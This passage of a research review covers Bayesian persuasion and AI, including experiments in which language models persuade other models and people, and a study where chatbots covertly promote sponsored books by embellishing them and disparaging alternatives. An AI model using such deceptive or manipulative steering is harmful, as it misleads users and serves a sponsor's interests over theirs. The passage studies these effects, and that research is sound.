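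Zhu and colleagues cite Bayesian persuasion as related work, but their system acts directly on the user's interests instead of sending messages about an unknown state. Their evidence is also limited, because a second model simulated the users' reactions and the setup assumes that users accept every recommendation. The results therefore don't show that real users' tastes would change. Even if they did, a user who moved toward romances, for example, might simply have discovered that he likes them.

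*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models an AI whose actions can change the user's reward function, and examines which version of that function the AI should serve. Suppose a listener rates pop at 6 and jazz at 2, but after a month of jazz she would rate jazz at 9 and pop at 4. An AI that maximizes her eventual ratings will change her taste, since 9 is more than 6. An AI that serves her present ratings will keep playing pop. An AI that acts only when both versions of her approve will rarely help anyone acquire a taste that takes effort. The paper compares eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve and finds that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious.

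In Bayesian persuasion, the user's payoff function is fixed, so we can use it to judge whether she gained. If the AI can change that function, the model no longer has a neutral standard, and someone has to choose which standard to use.

### The average belief as a test

Bayes plausibility suggests a partial check on these problems. If users have the right prior and a correct model of how the AI picks its messages, their average belief after the conversation must equal their average belief before it. An evaluator could ask many users how likely a plan is to suit them, before and after they talk to the assistant, and compare the averages. If the averages differ systematically, persuasion of correctly informed Bayesians can't explain the difference, however skilled the persuader is.

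The over-reacting shopper fails the test. Her belief is 0.5 when she sees a badge, which happens in 69.2 percent of cases, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.346 instead of 0.3. A naive user would fail by a wider margin. If she trusted the 90/20 badge but the assistant put it on every plan, her average belief would rise from 0.3 to 0.66.

The same check applies to tastes. If listeners expect a 20 percent chance that they will like jazz, and that expectation is well founded, about 20 percent should find that they like it after enough listening. If 60 percent end up liking it, discovery alone can't explain the result.

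Interpreting a drift takes care. The averages must run over many independent cases. If everybody asks about the same vaccine and it is safe, good evidence will rightly move them all in one direction. A drift may also mean that the AI is correcting a mistaken prior. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* studies what people with different priors should expect of each other's beliefs. With two states, a Bayesian who knows the scheme but starts from the wrong prior has an average change in belief of

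(true rate − her prior) × (her average belief when the plan suits her − her average belief when it does not)

The second factor lies between 0 and 1, so her average belief moves toward the true rate but never past it. The shopper who started at 0.4 ends up at 0.383 on average. A drift away from the true rate is therefore more suspicious than a drift toward it, at least with two states. This rule can fail with three states, as in the bureaucrat example. If the politician's figures are correct, her experiment moves his average estimate from 1.7 to 1.8, away from the true value of 1.1.

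A stable average shows much less. The shopper's beliefs still average exactly 0.3 when they move half as far as they should, because her errors in the two directions cancel. A sycophantic assistant can make people with opposite views more certain without changing the average. The scheme that works best for the assistant when users are Bayesian also passes the test, although those users gain nothing from it. The test measures only beliefs about the plan, so it wouldn't detect an assistant that made users want the plan more without changing how likely they think it is to suit them.

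### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

These three words overlap in everyday speech, and formal work doesn't always separate them in the same way. In *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State*, Brown and Nadendla (2020) say that a sender uses "strategic manipulation" if the expected rewards it reports differ from the ones it believes in. In their model, the receiver gives the report a weight equal to her trust and gives the remaining weight to her own prior.

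This definition covers some well-meant exaggeration. Suppose an AI estimates that option A is worth 6 to the user, while she thinks it is worth 3, and both value option B at 5. If her trust in the AI is one half, an honest report raises her estimate of A to 4.5, and she picks B. If the AI reports 8 instead, her estimate rises to 5.5, and she picks A, which the AI considers better for her. In Brown and Nadendla's model, a sender has no reason to misreport to someone who trusts it completely, because its aim is for her to choose the option it estimates to have the highest reward. A commercial assistant usually has other aims, and complete trust would then make misreporting easier.

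When an AI chooses its messages strategically, it is more useful to distinguish persuasion from deception by what the AI's success depends on. In persuasion, the AI gains even though the user knows how it selects its messages and weighs them correctly. The 3/7 badge works this way on the Bayesian shopper. Deception depends on the user misunderstanding how the AI selects its messages. The same badge deceives a shopper who thinks only suitable plans carry it, because she becomes certain that a badged plan is suitable when she should think the probability is 50 percent. An AI can deceive without making any false statement, as when a chatbot picks true facts that support naive users' views.

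Manipulation influences a shopper's choice in a way that doesn't depend on her weighing the evidence properly. Putting the badge on 56 percent of unsuitable plans manipulates a shopper who over-reacts to it. A campaign that made her want the plan whether or not it suited her would also be manipulation.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the scheme would end the deception, since a shopper who learned how often unsuitable plans carry the badge would correct her belief. It would not help a shopper who over-reacts, because she already knows the figure and needs help with the arithmetic. Neither remedy would help someone whose tastes the AI has changed.

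Some cases are borderline. An assistant that sells to people who overestimate their chances, without correcting them, hides nothing about its badge and doesn't exploit any error in how they update their beliefs. Most people would still call it dishonest if it had the right figure and didn't share it. These definitions also don't require anyone to intend the result. A developer that trains an assistant only to increase sales could end up with the 56 percent badge without knowing that its users over-react.

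## Language models tested as persuaders

In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, an early experiment with language models, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Bayesian persuasion to help the receiver. They trained a small model to choose which hints to send to a larger one. When the small model was GPT-2, from 2019, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1 percent in mathematics and 13.7 percent in writing code. Later experiments gave the sender its own goals, as in the shopping example.

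### From probabilities to sentences

When messages are free text, researchers must first decide what represents the state, the prior and the signaling scheme. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* has one model argue for a debatable claim and measures how far another model's stance moves. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns textbook examples, including the prosecutor and the judge, into written exchanges between models. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the persuader describe its signaling scheme in its message.

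| In the theory | *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* | Li and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Which position on the claim is right | Whether a student is strong, or a defendant guilty | Whether an option is good or bad for the receiver |
| Prior | The receiver's stance before any message | A given probability, such as 1/3 for "strong" | Beliefs written into the scenario, or left for the models to infer |
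| Signaling scheme | The sender's way of arguing, unknown to the receiver | Writing instructions, copied into the receiver's prompt | The persuader's own account of how often it is honest |
| Sender's payoff | The receiver's final stance, from 1 to 7 | 1 if the receiver hires or convicts | 1 if the receiver accepts |
| Main measure | Change in stance | How often the sender lies or tells the truth | Share of scenarios in which the receiver accepts |

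The third row matters most. A receiver who doesn't know the scheme has to guess how the sender picks its arguments, so only the second and third designs try to reproduce commitment.

### One model arguing with another

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* takes 475 claims from four collections of human arguments, such as Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. The receiver picks one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the persuasion gain is the change in this score. Each sender gets one round to argue its case in some tests and three rounds in others.

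| Sender | Receiver | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to persuade | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
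| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to persuade | Mistral 7B | 1.45 | 1.67 |

Stronger senders had larger persuasion gains, and most of the difference appeared only when they could respond to the receiver. The small Llama model was trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples, with the persuasion gain as its reward. It trained only against Llama 3.1 8B but also became more persuasive against Mistral, so it had learned more than the quirks of one receiver.

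The choice of receiver matters even more. An untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1, the best sender in the study, moved Llama. A gain of 1.3 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model received the message.

The larger gains also exceed what the theory allows. Suppose a receiver reports the whole number closest to the level of support it expects the claim to deserve. Rounding changes each report by at most half a point, and by Bayes plausibility the expectation doesn't change on average, so the average gain from first to last report can be at most one point. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded this limit with both receivers in the table. Either the receivers started out too skeptical of these particular claims, or they gave one-sided arguments more weight than a Bayesian who knew the sender's aim would.

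Two other findings fit the theory better. Gains were generally larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim, much as the shopping assistant gains most from users just short of buying. Larger models also varied their messages more between rounds. The study treats this as a sign of strategic disclosure, but a sender can vary its wording without withholding anything.

### Telling the receiver the scheme

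Li and colleagues come closer to the original model. In one of their games, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. The professor's best scheme is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, so that the employer hires two thirds of all students.

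The sender's scheme consists of instructions for writing the letter, such as "Tone: positive". A search program improves these instructions step by step:

1. It plays the current instructions for professor and employer against each other and records the payoffs.
2. It asks a language model to propose a better instruction for each side, given what the other side is doing.
3. It adds the proposals to the pool and recalculates how often each side should use each instruction.
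4. It stops when neither side can find an improvement.

A model scores how strongly each letter supports the student, and the program rounds the score to "recommend" or "don't recommend" so that the results can be compared with the theory. As expected, the senders learned to describe strong students and guilty defendants accurately while misdescribing some of the others. After ten rounds of the search, the two sides could gain only about 0.1 by changing their strategies.

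Two details make this success harder to interpret. The models' safety training made them poor at hiding information, so Li and colleagues added a second model that rated how much each letter concealed and prompted revisions, though the final results were similar without it. Removing commitment also made little difference to how often the sender lied, although in theory the professor's scheme should fail without it. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play had already given the sender a reputation to protect. The receivers may also have made little use of the instructions in their prompt, just as some students in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment ignored their own power to commit.

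He et al. do without commitment. Their persuader might tell a car buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the persuader will lie 80 percent of the time. It then describes the car, and the buyer can combine the two statements using Bayes' rule. One version of the persuader shows its calculations, and another makes the same case in everyday language. The study compared both with a simple appeal and a stronger one that used classic rhetoric, across 100 scenarios and five receiver models.

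When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and had the receiver's payoffs, the version with calculations succeeded 98 percent of the time and the everyday version 83 percent, compared with 58 and 56 percent for the two ordinary appeals. The gap was much smaller when the models had to infer the payoffs from the scenario. The version with calculations then succeeded 87 percent of the time and the everyday version 96 percent, compared with 84 and 86 percent for the ordinary appeals.

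However, nothing forces the persuader to describe its scheme truthfully. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends every plan but tells users that it recommends only 3/7 of unsuitable ones. A user who believes this has a posterior of 0.5 that a recommended plan is suitable and buys every time, but only 30 percent of the plans suit her. A user who realizes that the assistant can describe its scheme however it likes should ignore the description. Such a description is cheap talk, and the success rate doesn't measure whether the persuader followed the scheme it described.

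To test whether receivers followed the reasoning, He and colleagues also replaced the correct calculations with wrong ones, or with irrelevant ones in the same format.

| Calculations in the message | Receiver told about Bayesian persuasion | Receiver not told |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |

Receivers noticed wrong calculations, but irrelevant ones were almost as persuasive as correct ones. With 100 scenarios in each cell, chance could explain the differences between the first two rows. He and colleagues conclude that appearing authoritative accounts for more of the effect than correct Bayesian reasoning does.

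Another test tripled the receiver's loss from a bad outcome. Success for the version with calculations fell from 96 to 31 percent, as one would expect if the receiver weighs her payoffs. Success for the everyday version fell only from 58 to 50 percent. He and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to natural language strongly affecting the receiver's beliefs, but it could equally mean that the receivers had stopped weighing the loss.

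### Framing before signaling

Wording can also change a person's starting belief. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) splits a sender's message into two parts, framing and a signal. The framing, such as an advertising slogan, is the same in every state and sets the receiver's prior. The signal depends on the state, and the receiver updates on it by Bayes' rule. A fully Bayesian user would learn nothing from a slogan that every plan carries, so the model adds one psychological effect, that framing changes the prior, and keeps the rest of the theory.

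A slogan that raised the shopper's prior from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase sales from 60 to 76.7 percent, as in the earlier example of a mistaken prior. If the slogan raised the prior to 0.5, every shopper would buy, even without a badge.

Framing is risky when the sender can't adjust the scheme to match. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (Their text reverses the two states.) If the judge starts with a 33 percent probability of guilt, a recommendation to convict raises it to 49.6 percent, just short of the 50 percent she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone. If the framing raises her prior to one third, the same recommendation brings her to exactly 50 percent, and she convicts two thirds of defendants.

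Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps occur in almost every problem where some message is possible in all states. Finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is NP-hard, even if the sender can predict the effect of every framing perfectly. When the sender chooses the framing and the scheme together, its best payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's prior, because it can make up for a slightly weaker framing with a slightly more honest signal. Small errors in predicting a framing's effect then reduce the sender's payoff only slightly.

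One test of the joint method used a fictional outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract style-conscious buyers. The slogan and product description are the framing, and discounts are the signals. One language model writes slogans, another estimates what buyers would believe after reading them, and a third checks them for false statements. A linear program then finds the best discount scheme for those beliefs, and its score guides the next slogan. Over repeated attempts, the models found slogans that scored better than the real brand description they started from.

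These scores are predictions by GPT-5.2 and involve no real purchases. Dütting and colleagues compared its estimates for the original description with the judgments of 55 people, who said which of two product types the description made more likely. The estimates were very close to the participants' combined answer. But the comparison covered only this description and none of the optimized slogans, and the participants were judging what a typical buyer would think.

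### Learning the scheme through repeated play

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let both the sender and the receiver learn from experience. Their agents are simple learning programs with no language ability, which makes them easier to compare with the theory. In the recommendation-letter game, the sender fixes its scheme for 50 interactions at a time, and the receiver can see the scheme.

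Over the course of 200,000 interactions, the sender settled on two schemes. One recommended every strong student and 45 percent of weak ones, just below the theoretical limit of 50 percent. The other recommended no strong students and 55 percent of weak ones. It carries the same information with the labels reversed, because the lack of a recommendation is now the favorable signal. The receiver learned to interpret both schemes. The sender earned 0.54 on average, compared with a theoretical best of 0.67, and the receiver earned 0.06.

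In a second game, the receiver collects apples on a grid and the sender recommends each move. When the sender cared only about diamonds and the receiver could see about a tenth of the grid, the sender learned to give purely selfish advice. The receiver still did better than it would have alone, with a score of −6 instead of −21. When it could see about half of the grid, it scored 35 with advice and 12 without. Better information of its own made it less dependent on the sender, which then had to offer more useful advice. (In the earlier example of the independent review, outside information had the opposite effect and made the AI fall silent.)

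When the sender could charge for advice and visibility was poor, the sender took at least 80 percent of the receiver's reward, and the receiver's score fell from 54 to 6, even though the two sides wanted exactly the same thing. How much a user gains from an aligned assistant therefore also depends on who sets the price.

### What model receivers show about people

People had only a small part in the studies that used language models as receivers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, 45 participants read 149 conversations between models and mostly found the direction and size of the receiver's changes of stance plausible. In a study by He and colleagues, 25 AI researchers compared messages and preferred those based on Bayesian persuasion 63 percent of the time. Neither study measured whether the participants themselves changed their minds.

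The AI researchers liked the everyday version best, whereas the model judges favored the one with calculations. Participants said the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they hadn't checked them, and one compared the calculations to a teacher working through a problem on the blackboard. The smallest receiver models tended to accept almost any argument.

Larger models pose a different problem. Cheng and colleagues found that they update roughly like Bayesians by default, while people depart from Bayes' rule in systematic ways, so a persuader that works well on these models may do better or worse with people. Models are useful as receivers for comparing many senders cheaply and for checking whether a sender can find a known optimum, but measuring how much a chatbot persuades people requires human participants.

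### Political persuasion and the amount of information

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

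| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar limits, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. They conclude that the advantage came from supplying more information faster.

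This explains the AI's advantage over the debaters better than it explains why either side persuaded anyone. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removed only about 4 of the 14 points of its effect. The limits also changed length and speed together, and a long reply can impress readers as well as inform them. Coached debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

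People's average rating moved in the direction the persuader wanted. This does not by itself show a violation of Bayes plausibility, because the debaters had picked proposals they expected to argue well, and good evidence can rightly move everyone in one direction, as with the question about vaccines. A stricter test would have the AI argue for each proposal with half of the participants and against it with the rest. If the participants were Bayesians who knew about this arrangement, the two groups could not, on average, move in opposite directions on a question with two possible answers. If real participants did, they would be giving one-sided arguments too much weight.

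Changes in stated opinion may also be shallow, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a further experiment that measured real donations to Save the Children. The AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers. This result shows that the AI's influence extends to behavior, but it does not show what causes the effect, because an appeal for money can work through sympathy as well as facts.

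*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study also led by Hackenburg, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people. It found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive, largely by getting them to supply more information, also tended to make their claims less accurate. A chatbot that persuades with false claims depends on users overestimating its reliability, so it deceives them in the sense defined earlier.

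### Commercial persuasion and the choice of what to say

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the shopping example. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

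The last column of the table measures whether participants noticed the promotion. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the column gives the average score.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
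| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made a significant difference only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly from one another. The label did not significantly reduce sales.

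Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot's enthusiasm carried no information about which book would suit a reader. A Bayesian who knew this would have ignored it and chosen a sponsored book about a fifth of the time. Participants who saw labels chose one more than twice as often. But they could not know that sponsorship was random, and in a real shop a sponsored book might be one that the publisher expects to be popular. A label also shows only which books are sponsored, not how the chatbot slants its descriptions, which a user would need to know to correct for the slant.

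The models rarely made things up. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, although embellishment was 43 points more common. Much of the slant came from how the models presented the other books. They added caveats to them far more often, described them flatly and wrote 67 fewer words about them. These habits predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation. A chatbot can therefore steer a shopper with few false statements by giving reasons against the other books.

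This kind of selection differs from the best scheme in the theory, in which the committed shopping assistant leaves the badge off some unsuitable plans so that the badge stays credible. In the experiment, the chatbot that promoted most openly sold the most, and the one that held back to hide its aim sold a third less. Participants shopped only once and had no record of earlier recommendations, so restraint could not earn the chatbot credibility, and its success depended on trust they already had.

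It's less clear how much the participants lost. After choosing, they could exchange the book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept their book about as often as everyone else. But more than 60 percent of every group took the dollar. Most participants evidently cared little about which book they got, and people who are almost indifferent are easy to steer and lose little by it. When participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels all along. Salvi and colleagues tested only cheap e-books in a single session, so the size of the effect and the user's loss may both differ for a loan or a medical treatment.
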